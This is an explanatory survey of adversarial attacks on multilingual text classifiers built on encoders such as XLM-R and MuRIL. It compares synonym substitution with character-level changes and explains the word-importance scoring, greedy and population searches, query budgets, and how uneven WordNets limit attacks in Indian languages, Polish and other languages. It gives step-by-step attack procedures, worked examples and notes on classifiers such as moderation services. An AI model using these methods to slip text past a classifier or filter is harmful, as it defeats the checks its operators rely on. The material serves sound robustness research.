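# Synonym substitution attacks on multilingual language models, compared with character-level attacks

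## Text classifiers, subword tokens and adversarial changes

A synonym substitution attack is a way to make a text classifier fail. The attacker replaces a few words of a text with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, while trying to preserve the meaning. A character-level attack has the same purpose but changes, adds, removes or swaps single characters within words. Researchers run both attacks mainly to measure how much a classifier's answers depend on exact wording and spelling. Most of the early work was on English. Many classifiers now handle dozens of languages with one model, and there is no reason to expect such a model to be equally fragile in all of them.

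### Classifiers and multilingual encoders

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set, usually with a probability for each label. A sentiment classifier labels a product review as positive or negative. Other classifiers sort news by topic or filter spam, and some classify a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that a change is working before the label changes, for example when the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

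Most multilingual classifiers in this literature start from a multilingual encoder, a neural network that turns text in many languages into numerical representations. Developers first train the encoder to predict hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained the encoder XLM-R this way on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. Developers then fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

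Labelled examples are often available only in English, so developers often fine-tune a classifier on English and then run it directly on other languages, a practice called zero-shot transfer. This works because the languages share one set of parameters, but sharing them among more languages can reduce accuracy. When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of training languages from 7 to 100 without changing the model's size, its average accuracy on a sentence-pair task fell from 71.8% to 67.7%.

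Three other encoders come up repeatedly alongside XLM-R. The oldest, mBERT, is the multilingual version of Google's BERT and was trained only on Wikipedia text. *MuRIL* (Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a Google model of the same name that covers just 16 Indian languages and English. Its training data also include translations and Indian-language text in Latin letters. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndicBERTv2, which was trained on 23 Indian languages and English so that the Indian languages would not have to share the model's capacity with unrelated languages that have more training data.

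### Subword tokens

Before text reaches any of these encoders, a program called a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer usually keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. If the vocabulary has no entry for "unwatchable" but has "un", "watch" and "able", the model receives those three pieces. This lets the model process words that were not in its training data.

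The languages in a multilingual encoder share one vocabulary. XLM-R has 250,000 entries for 100 languages, and MuRIL has 197,285 for 17. A language with a small share has few whole words in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks its words into more pieces. Khanuja and colleagues argue that meaning is lost as the number of pieces grows. Doddapaneni and colleagues compared how much the four encoders split words in Indian languages. They also fine-tuned each encoder on English Amazon reviews and tested it on IndicSentiment, a set of human-translated product reviews in 13 Indian languages.

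| Encoder | Indian languages among all training languages | Subword tokens per word | Average accuracy on IndicSentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 11 of 104 | 2.8 | 69.5% |
| XLM-R | 15 of 100 | 2.2 | 84.0% |
| MuRIL | 16 of 17 | 1.7 | 85.1% |
| IndicBERTv2 | 23 of 24 | 1.7 | 88.3% |

The encoders that split words into fewer pieces also classify better, but tokenization may not explain the whole difference, because they were also trained on more and cleaner Indian-language text. In an attack, a synonym replaces one ordinary token sequence with another, whereas a changed character can make the tokenizer split the word in a new place.

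### One review, two attacks

An adversarial example, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, define it, is an altered version of an original input on which a model fails although it handled the original as expected. For text classifiers, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions on the altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$:

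$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $X$ the original text, $\mathrm{Sim}$ a score for how similar the two texts are, and $\epsilon$ the similarity threshold, the lowest score the attacker will accept. The second condition matters most, because without it the attacker could replace "good" with "bad", and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

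*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses a five-word film review as an example. The first two lines below come from the paper, and the third, added for comparison, makes a character-level change to the same word.

- Original: Perfect performance by the actor
- Synonym: **Spotless** performance by the actor
- Character: **Perfact** performance by the actor

A sentiment classifier built on BERT rated the original positive with 99% confidence and the "spotless" version negative with 100% confidence. The misspelling is only an illustration, and nobody has reported whether it would fool that classifier. But changing a single character can fool a classifier, as *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024), by Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, shows with a Malayalam review that means "It smells very bad". Replacing a *da* with a *bha* in the word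 for "smelly" changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

Readers of the altered reviews will notice that "perfact" is a mistake, but they will immediately understand it as "perfect". An ordinary spell checker placed in front of the classifier might also correct it. "Spotless" would pass any spell checker, but it may not mean the same as "perfect". It can describe a performance, though it sounds slightly off, and a worse choice from the same list of synonyms might change what the review says.

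Many attackers take their synonyms from a WordNet. The original WordNet is a large lexical database of English that groups words sharing a sense into synsets. Other languages have their own WordNets, which vary in size and quality, such as IndoWordNet for the languages of India.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts, called queries, and observe the predictions and confidence scores. Someone outside a company who tests its online moderation service is in roughly this position. With white-box access, the attacker can also inspect the parameters and use them to calculate which words to change. A black-box attacker has to find those words by trial, which can take many queries. Against BERT, the attack of Jin and colleagues used 166 queries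 on average for film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

### Two ways to count the damage

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly once the attacker has finished. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Suppose a model classifies 94 of 100 texts correctly before an attack and 47 after it. Its after-attack accuracy is 47/100 = 0.47. The attack has overturned 47 of the 94 correct answers, so the attack success rate is

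$$\frac{94 - 47}{94} = 0.50$$

The six texts that the model misclassified before the attack lower its accuracy, but the attack success rate excludes them because the attack had no correct prediction to change.

Reporting both after-attack accuracy and attack success rate helps when models start from different accuracies, as multilingual models do across languages. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.30 in one language and from 0.60 to 0.30 in another, after-attack accuracy is the same in both. The attack success rate, however, is 0.67 in the first language and 0.50 in the second, so the attack did more harm in the language where the model was originally more accurate.

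Papers define "success rate" differently, so their figures can be compared only after checking how each was computed. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, which gives 0.47 instead of 0.50 in the example of the 100 texts. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of successful adversarial examples by all the sampled texts, including any that the model had already misclassified, which also gives 0.47. The gap between the plain difference in accuracy and the share of correct answers overturned is small for a strong model and large for a weak one. If accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the difference is 0.30, but the share overturned is 0.50. The Arabic paper also uses "accuracy" in an unusual way, to mean the average of the model's prediction scores rather than the share of correct answers.

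### Synonym attacks in English, 2018 to 2020

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first black-box synonym attacks. The attack took synonyms from an embedding space, where words of similar meaning lie close together. It then recombined altered reviews over several generations, keeping those that misled the classifier most. In one negative film review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" and made a few similar swaps, and the classifier judged the result positive. Of 1,000 reviews that the classifier had first judged correctly, the attack succeeded on 97%, changing about 15% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers also labeled altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

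Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their synonyms from WordNet. On film reviews, their attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing fewer than 4% of the words. On news, the accuracy of a classifier with four topics fell only from 90.56% to 56.72%, and Ren and colleagues observed that their attack was weaker when there were more than two labels.

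But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. TextFooler, an attack Jin and colleagues published in the same year, cut a similar classifier's accuracy on the same news collection from 91.5% to 1.5%. It considers up to 50 candidates for each word, drawn from an embedding space, while WordNet typically offers a handful. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the larger supply of candidates probably explains a good part of the gap. If so, WordNet-based attacks may be weaker in any language whose WordNet is smaller than the English one. TextFooler also cut the accuracy of BERT, then among the strongest models available, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews, an attack success rate of about 0.87.

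*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) took its candidate substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. By 2020, Morris and colleagues had collected 16 attacks in TextAttack, a software library that lets users run them all in the same way. Three of the 16 change characters, and most of the rest swap whole words.

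The library also made it easy to run both kinds of attack on one model. The accuracy of a small English sentiment classifier fell from 77.3% to 23.5% under DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, and to 2.2% under TextFooler, a synonym attack. But each attack had its own rules about which changes to allow, so the result doesn't show that synonyms are more harmful than typing errors in general.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike" in a description of a film. They tightened the similarity thresholds until human judges were more satisfied and added a grammar check, and TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The high early success rates therefore partly reflect how much change in meaning the attacks allowed. *Are Synonym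 Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) later reported that four widely used substitution methods produce a large fraction of invalid replacements, and that attacks based on WordNet don't account for which sense of a word the sentence needs.

Tests in other languages mostly came later. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) could name only a few attacks on Chinese and Arabic, and described multilingual classifiers as largely overlooked. Part of the difficulty was practical, because TextFooler needs English word vectors, a program that identifies English parts of speech and a list of English function words to leave unchanged. When Roth and colleagues adapted two other English attacks to a multilingual classifier, they had to swap in multilingual components and drop the rules about function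 words and parts of speech. Ghosh and colleagues found no reliable lists of function words for several of the Indian languages they studied. Their study, the first to attack Indian-language encoders, covers twelve languages and includes both character changes and synonyms from IndoWordNet.

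## How the attack chooses words and replacements

Ghosh and colleagues adapted their attack from TextFooler and BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020). The attacker finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, then replaces them one at a time until the label changes. Character-level and synonym attacks use much the same search, but the former takes its replacements from a list of misspelled versions of each word and the latter from a list of synonyms.

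Random synonyms lower a classifier's accuracy much less than synonyms chosen by a search. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) put random synonyms into film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 77.5%. It fell to 13.5% under PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues that queries the classifier to choose both the words to replace and their synonyms.

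### The importance score

The attacker first submits the unaltered text and records the predicted label and its probability. The attacker then removes one word at a time and submits each of the resulting texts. TextFooler deletes the word. Ghosh and colleagues put a mask token in its place, the marker that stands for a hidden word when developers train an encoder. Both attacks then give word $w_i$ the same importance score:

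$$I_{w_i} = \big[p_y(W) - p_y(W_{\setminus i})\big] + \mathbb{1}(\bar{y} \neq y)\,\big[p_{\bar{y}}(W_{\setminus i}) - p_{\bar{y}}(W)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the text, $W_{\setminus i}$ the text without the word, $y$ the label predicted for the full text and $\bar{y}$ the label predicted without the word. The first bracket is the fall in the original label's probability. The second bracket is the rise in the new label's probability. It is multiplied by $\mathbb{1}(\bar{y} \neq y)$, which equals 1 if removing the word changes the label and 0 otherwise.

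The second term gives extra weight to words whose removal produces a wrong answer. Suppose a news classifier gives a text 0.50 for sports, 0.40 for business and 0.10 for politics. Removing word A changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Sports falls by 0.10 but is still highest, so A scores 0.10. Removing word B instead changes them to 0.43, 0.50 and 0.07. Sports falls by only 0.07, but business rises by 0.10 and becomes highest, so B scores 0.17 and the attacker tries B before A.

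With only two labels, the second term doesn't change the order of the words. Any probability one label loses goes to the other, so the term doubles the score of each word whose removal changes the label, and those words already had the highest scores. In the Indian-language study, the term could therefore change the order for the sentence-pair task, which has three labels, but not for positive and negative reviews. BERT-Attack leaves the term out.

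### From a ranked list to a changed label

Once every word has a score, the attack runs as follows:

1. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the next word on the list and look up its candidates.
3. Discard candidates that fail the checks, for instance because they are a different part of speech or move the text too far from its original meaning.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the current text and query the classifier.
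5. If a candidate changes the label, keep it and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the original label's probability most, and go back to step 2.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label changes. TextFooler adds two refinements. When several candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. When no candidate lowers the probability of the original label, it leaves the word unchanged. This search is called greedy because it takes the best available option at each step and never revisits an earlier choice.

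The probabilities in this example are invented. A classifier has to label the six-word review "A dull story with weak acting" as negative or positive.

| Query | Text submitted | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dull story with weak acting | 0.94 |
| 2 | the same without "a" | 0.94 |
| 3 | the same without "dull" | 0.44 |
| 4 | the same without "story" | 0.92 |
| 5 | the same without "with" | 0.93 |
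| 6 | the same without "weak" | 0.70 |
| 7 | the same without "acting" | 0.90 |
| 8 | A **boring** story with weak acting | 0.95 |
| 9 | A **tedious** story with weak acting | 0.83 |
| 10 | A **slow** story with weak acting | 0.71 |
| 11 | A slow story with **feeble** acting | 0.66 |
| 12 | A slow story with **faint** acting | 0.54 |
| 13 | A slow story with **frail** acting | 0.38 |

Removing "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.50 and changes the label, so the second term adds the 0.50 that "positive" gains, and the score is 1.00. "Weak" scores 0.24 and no other word scores more than 0.04, so the attacker starts with "dull". One candidate, "muffled", can replace "dull" when it describes a sound but not a story, so it fails the similarity check and uses no query. None of the other three candidates changes the label, so the attacker keeps "slow", which lowers the probability of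 "negative" most, and moves on to "weak". Replacing "weak" with "frail" brings that probability below one half, and the attack stops after two replacements and 13 queries, seven of which it made before replacing anything. A reader would still take the result as a bad review, though "frail acting" is an odd phrase.

### PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still be useless to the attacker, because it has no synonyms or only harmless ones. PWWS deals with this by finding the best synonym for every word before it decides on an order. For each word, Ren and colleagues try all the WordNet synonyms in the original text and keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. Call that fall $\Delta P_i^*$. They also measure the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the fall in probability when an "unknown word" token takes its place. The attack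 then replaces words in descending order of

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The fraction, known as a softmax, turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1 and reduces the relative differences between them. In the invented review, "dull" has a saliency of 0.50 and "weak" 0.24, but the weight for "dull" is only $e^{0.26} \approx 1.3$ times as large. The order of replacement therefore depends mostly on how much damage the best synonym does.

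Ren and colleagues tested how much the order of replacement matters by attacking one film-review classifier in several ways, always with WordNet synonyms. Random synonyms reduced its accuracy from 86.55% to 45.36%. Replacing words from left to right with the best synonym for each reduced it to 10.00%, and using the full PWWS order reduced it to 5.50%. Random synonyms accounted for about half of the total drop, and choosing the best synonym for each word accounted for most of the rest. The order mainly reduced the number of words replaced, from 15.1% in the left-to-right attack to 3.8% in PWWS.

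Two peculiarities of PWWS matter when comparing results. It chooses every synonym using the original text and doesn't retest its choices as the text changes, whereas TextFooler tests candidates in the text as altered so far. PWWS also swaps names, such as one place name for another, even though they aren't synonyms. Wang and Wang turned off these name swaps.

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, takes candidates from an embedding space and accepts only those whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two word vectors point in the same direction. TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. Ordinary vectors would be risky because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives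 the example of "expensive", whose nearest neighbours in a common English embedding space include "cheaper".

A dictionary or an embedding space gives the same candidates for a word whatever sentence it appears in. BERT-Attack's candidates depend on the sentence because they come from a masked language model, the same kind of model as the encoders under attack. The model processes the whole text once and outputs the most probable words for each position. BERT-Attack leaves the target word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model could just as well predict "dog". Even with the word visible, the model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms.

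On film reviews of about 215 words, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries and 16 seconds per review on average, while TextFooler needed 1,134 queries and 42 seconds. BERT-Attack also reduced BERT's accuracy slightly more, to 11.4% rather than 13.6%. But TextAttack's maintainers warn that their own version of BERT-Attack is "super slow" and suggest trying fewer candidates.

How BERT-Attack handles split words may be part of the reason. When the tokenizer splits a word into $t$ pieces, BERT-Attack takes $K$ proposals for each piece and ranks all $K^t$ combinations. With ten proposals per piece, a two-piece word has 100 combinations and a three-piece word has 1,000. This is manageable in English, where most words stay whole, but the same design would require far more computation in the Indian languages, where mBERT splits each word into 2.8 pieces on average.

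### What a greedy search misses

If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ candidates, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ possible altered texts. For 20 words with ten candidates each, that is about $7 \times 10^{20}$. No attacker can try them all, and a greedy attack covers only a tiny fraction. In the invented review, the attacker dropped "boring" at query 8 and never tried it together with a synonym for "weak", though the pair might have worked.

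Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness in attacks that fix the replacement order in advance. Replacing only the first and third words on the list may change the label when replacing the first three does not. An attack that follows the list in order never tries that combination, so it may replace more words than necessary.

Several methods search more widely than an attack that follows one fixed ranking of words. A full greedy search tries every candidate for every remaining word after each replacement. Beam search does the same but keeps several altered texts at each step, so a replacement that first looked second best can still lead to the best result. The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues runs for up to 20 rounds with a population of 60 altered texts. Particle swarm search also uses a population, but it mixes each text with the best version found so far from that text and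 the best found from any text in the population.

Papers that introduced a new search often also changed the candidates or the checks, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared searches using identical candidates and checks. The results below are for BERT with WordNet synonyms. The long reviews are Yelp reviews of businesses, and the short ones are film reviews. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

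| Search | Success rate, long reviews | Queries | Success rate, short reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Words ranked as in PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Full greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic search | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
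| Particle swarm search | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On the long reviews, the ranked search missed about a quarter of the successes that the swarm search found, but the swarm search used over 100 times as many queries. The gap in queries widens with length, because the queries of a ranked search grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of full greedy and beam search grow with the square of that number. Across 15 combinations of model, data and candidates, the genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 and succeeded more often in only one.

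The random order did surprisingly well. Jin and colleagues had found the ranking essential: when they changed randomly chosen words instead, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews stayed at 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the normal attack. But they held the share of changed words fixed, so the random attack could not make up for bad choices by changing more words. When Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the text, it changed 11.2% of the words in the long reviews, compared with 9.4% for the ranked attack. The importance score seems mainly to reduce the number of words changed, at least when WordNet supplies the synonyms. With HowNet, which supplies more candidates, the ranking raised the success rate on long reviews from 72.3% to 91.9%.

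### More candidates, more queries

The set of candidate replacements often affects the success rate more than the search method does. On the long reviews, the search that ranks words by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a bigger difference than between any two searches in the table. The two sources were tested with different similarity checks, so the candidates may not account for the whole difference. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeded more often when the language model proposed more words. Each extra candidate gives the attack another chance to change the label, but testing it usually takes another query.

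For the product reviews in the Indian-language study, IndoWordNet supplied 10.8 candidates per word in Hindi and 1.1 in Tamil. The attack used 98.5 queries per review in Hindi and 27.5 in Tamil. The difference in queries was proportionally smaller than the difference in candidates, even though the Hindi reviews were also longer, probably because an attack with many candidates tends to succeed before trying them all. With so few candidates, the attack is a much weaker test of a Tamil classifier than of a Hindi one.

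The query counts from that study are hard to compare with the English ones because they appear to leave out the queries used to score words. On one Malayalam task, for example, the average is about 4 queries for sentences of about 13 words.

### Masked words and broken phrases

The attack scores a word's importance by deleting or masking it, which often produces unnatural text. Deleting "dull" can leave good English, as in "A story with weak acting", but most sentences become ungrammatical when they lose a verb or a noun. Masking also produces unusual input, because a classifier normally sees no mask tokens during fine-tuning. The fall in probability may therefore partly reflect the unusual input rather than the importance of the missing word. In languages where the tokenizer splits words into several pieces, one mask token may also replace three or four tokens, which changes the input even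 more.

In English, ranking words by damaging the text does not seem to do much harm. Yoo and colleagues found that deleting a word worked about as well as replacing it with an "unknown" token. In 12 of 15 cases, these two black-box rankings did at least as well as a ranking computed from the model's gradients, which requires white-box access but no damaged texts. Whether the same is true of languages with heavily split words remains untested.

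Replacing words one by one can also break up fixed phrases. Yang and colleagues give the examples of "New York" becoming "Fresh York" and "machine learning" becoming "device learning". Their own attack first looks for a synonym of the two-word phrase and considers the single words only if there is none.

### Why English attacks skip stop words

Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "when", most of which serve a grammatical function. TextFooler scores them like any other word, then uses ready-made English stop-word lists to remove them from its list of words to replace. Jin and colleagues do this to keep the sentence grammatical. It also protects some of its meaning, since the stop words include "none". The original PWWS has no such step, but the version in TextAttack adds one.

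Ghosh and colleagues let their attack replace stop words because reliable lists of them were lacking and because they observed that these words were often crucial to a correct prediction. Stop words can matter in English too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the classifier judges whether "Some rooms have balconies" contradicts a second sentence, in which all of them do. Changing "some" to "many" turned the answer from "contradiction" to "neutral". But "many" isn't a synonym of "some", and replacing such a word can easily alter the meaning of a sentence.

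The decision probably matters more for character changes than for synonyms. WordNets cover nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so they list no synonyms for most grammatical words, while almost any word can be misspelled. In the Indian-language study, the character-level attack could therefore change words that the synonym attack mostly could not.

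## Synonyms from WordNets in different languages

An attack that takes its synonyms from a WordNet can try only the words that a lookup returns. In English, a lookup usually returns a usable synonym, but in a language with a small WordNet, or with dozens of forms for each word, it may return nothing or words that don't fit the sentence.

### Words, senses and synsets

A WordNet lists words in their dictionary forms and assigns each sense of a word to one synset. The English synset for the tiger as an animal, for example, contains "tiger" and "Panthera tigris". Relations connect synsets to one another. Bond (2026), in *Methods in Lexical Semantics*, shows that the tiger synset links up to its hypernym (a more general concept), "big cat", and down to its hyponyms (more specific concepts), "Bengal tiger" and "tigress".

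A pure synonym attack replaces a word only with other members of its synset, and most synsets have few. The English WordNet has about 207,000 senses in 118,000 synsets, an average of 1.8 words per synset. With an average that low, roughly a quarter or more of the synsets must contain only one word, which leaves no replacement.

### One lookup, from sentence to replacement

Take the invented Polish sentence *Mieliśmy sympatyczną kelnerkę*, "We had a nice waitress". To replace the adjective properly, the attacker has to do five things:

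1. Find the dictionary form. *Sympatyczną* is a feminine singular form, in the case that marks a direct object. A program called a lemmatiser traces it back to *sympatyczny*.
2. Look up *sympatyczny* and collect its synsets, one for each sense.
3. Choose the synset that fits a remark about a waitress.
4. List the other members. Suppose one of them is *miły*, "pleasant".
5. Give the new word the old word's ending. An inflection tool turns *miły* into *miłą*.

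The result, *Mieliśmy miłą kelnerkę*, is good Polish and means nearly the same thing. The adjectives come from *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025), where an attack on Polish models replaces *sympatyczny* with *miły* in the masculine and *sympatyczna* with *miła* in the feminine.

A cruder attack skips the lemmatiser, the choice of sense and the inflection tool. It looks up the word exactly as it appears in the text (its surface form), collects the members of every synset it finds, and inserts them unchanged. It would find nothing for *sympatyczną*, which is not a dictionary form.

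### IndoWordNet

IndoWordNet covers 18 languages of India. Its builders started with Hindi in 2000 and added the other languages by a method they call expansion (Kanojia, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2022, *Indian Language Wordnets and their Linkages with Princeton WordNet*). Lexicographers first write a Hindi synset, link it to other synsets and number it. Lexicographers for Marathi or Tamil then fill the same numbered synset with words of their own language, and the relations between Hindi synsets carry over. Relations between individual words don't carry over (*Creation of lexical relations for indoWordNet*, 2014), so each language needs its own.

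The rules for building a WordNet require that the members of a synset can replace one another, in the same sense, in the entry's example sentence. This helps an attacker, but a word that fits the example sentence may still sound odd in a product review.

The table gives the WordNet sizes reported by Kanojia and colleagues for the twelve languages in the Indian-language study. The last two columns describe the product reviews that Ghosh and colleagues attacked.

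| Language | Family | Synsets | Characters per word | Words per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 40,371 | 4 | 30 |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | 36,346 | 5 | 24 |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 35,599 | 5 | 26 |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | 35,284 | 5 | 23 |
| Punjabi | Indo-Aryan | 32,364 | 4 | 30 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 32,226 | 6 | 23 |
| Malayalam | Dravidian | 30,140 | 9 | 19 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | 25,419 | 8 | 21 |
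| Kannada | Dravidian | 22,042 | 8 | 20 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 21,091 | 7 | 22 |
| Bodo | Sino-Tibetan | 15,785 | 6 | 22 |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 14,958 | 5 | 24 |

Hindi has the most synsets because the project started with Hindi. Nepali, which the study left out, has the fewest of all 18 languages, at 11,713.

Building a WordNet by copying the structure of another saves a lot of work, but it can group words that aren't synonyms. Bond gives the example of Japanese, which has separate everyday words for an older sister (*ane*) and a younger one (*imōto*). A Japanese WordNet that copies the English synsets either omits these words or puts both under "sister", where an attack would treat them as synonyms. Hindi similarly has separate words for a father's older and younger brothers, so the lexicographers who linked Hindi to English kept two Hindi synsets and linked both to the English "uncle"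 as their hypernym.

### The Polish WordNet

The builders of the Polish WordNet, called Słowosieć in Polish and plWordNet in most papers, started in 2005 from a large collection of Polish text, not from a translation. *plWordNet 5.0* (Rudnicka, Alberski and Piasecki, 2025) reports that version 4.2 had 194,107 words with 294,842 senses in 228,308 synsets. The English WordNet has just over half as many synsets.

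This helps an attacker less than one would expect from the total, because the Polish synsets have only 1.3 words each on average, so at least 70% of them must contain a single word. The strict definition of a synset probably explains much of this. Piasecki and Dziob (2018) require the words in a synset to share their relations to other words, their stylistic register and, for verbs, their aspect (whether the action is completed or ongoing). A slang word and its neutral equivalent therefore belong in different synsets, linked by a relation called inter-register synonymy. An attacker who stays within the synset gets few candidates, but they should be close in meaning and tone. Following the inter-register links as well would yield more candidates, but could change the tone of the text, for example by making a polite review rude.

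### The Open Multilingual Wordnet

When Bond and his colleagues set out to build a Japanese WordNet, they found that few existing WordNets were free and almost every one had its own file format. The Open Multilingual Wordnet grew out of their efforts to fix this. It gathers openly licensed WordNets in a common format and links their synsets across languages, initially through the English synsets. *Linking and Extending an Open Multilingual Wordnet* (Bond and Foster, 2013) lists large WordNets for over 26 languages and small ones for 57 more.

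Bond (2026) reports 35 hand-curated WordNets, automatic word lists from Wiktionary for 250 languages, and short lists of basic vocabulary for 1,200. The Wiktionary and basic vocabulary lists are of little use to an attacker. A Wiktionary list may have as few as 100 senses, too few to cover most words in a review.

The curated WordNets are also uneven. The table shows some of those for which the Open Multilingual Wordnet publishes statistics, plus Polish figures from Rudnicka and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated by division.

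| Language | Synsets | Words | Senses | Words per synset | Senses per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 228,308 | 194,107 | 294,842 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| English | 117,659 | 156,584 | 206,978 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 58,597 | 90,411 | 148,705 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Indonesian | 37,111 | 37,934 | 97,142 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 9,916 | 18,003 | 37,342 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Bulgarian | 4,959 | 6,737 | 8,936 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
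| Albanian | 4,675 | 6,489 | 9,599 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Abui | 1,475 | 1,476 | 3,606 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The number of synsets in a WordNet poorly predicts how many candidates an attack will find. The Arabic WordNet has fewer than a tenth as many synsets as the English one, but its synsets contain twice as many words on average. An attack on Arabic text would therefore find no entry for many words, but many candidate synonyms for the rest.

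Which concepts a WordNet covers also matters. The Open Multilingual Wordnet reports how much of a core list of common concepts each language covers, and English covers 4,960 of them. The Bulgarian WordNet covers 4,920 with a total of 4,959 synsets. The Arabic WordNet is twice as large but covers only 2,354, so it may lack more of the words that people use in reviews.

Some apparent synonyms are different spellings of the same word. An older version of the Japanese WordNet listed six written forms under "protein", which a later version grouped into three words with variants. Replacing one spelling with another doesn't change the meaning, but it is closer to a character-level attack than to a synonym attack.

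### Word forms that the dictionary doesn't list

In Hindi, "in the house" is *ghar mẽ*, and *ghar* is already the dictionary form. In Tamil it is one word, *vīṭṭil*, which combines *vīṭu*, "house", with an ending that means "in". Searching a WordNet for *vīṭṭil* finds nothing, even if it has a full entry for *vīṭu*. A Hindi noun rarely has more than four forms, while a Tamil noun has about 16, counting the singular and plural of the eight traditional cases. Only one of the 16 is the dictionary form, and speakers can add further endings, such as one that means "also".

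A lemmatiser would reduce *vīṭṭil* to *vīṭu*, which has the near-synonym *illam*, "home". An inflection tool would then produce *illattil*, "in the home". With the lemmatiser alone, the attacker would have to insert plain *illam*, and the sentence would lose the meaning "in".

Synonym substitution is harder in the Malayalam review that means "It smells very bad". Its last word, *durgandhamullathaanu*, joins *durgandham*, "stench", to pieces that mean "having" and "is". A synonym attack would have to find the noun inside the word, replace it and join the pieces again, while Ghosh and colleagues could change one letter without knowing how the word is built. Compound words like this are common in Malayalam, which is why a review that takes 30 words in Hindi takes only 19 in Malayalam.

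Ghosh and colleagues don't mention a lemmatiser or an inflection tool. They describe taking each word's synonyms from IndoWordNet and sorting them by word-vector similarity to the original. They also planned a separate attack that would replace words with other inflected forms, but lacked the linguistic resources to test it fully. The synonym attack therefore most likely looked up words as written. The candidate counts are consistent with this, since the attack found only 1.9 candidates per word in Malayalam, compared with 3.4 in Assamese, although Malayalam has twice as many synsets. Malayalam synsets may also have fewer members, and measuring how much each cause contributes would require a run that uses a lemmatiser.

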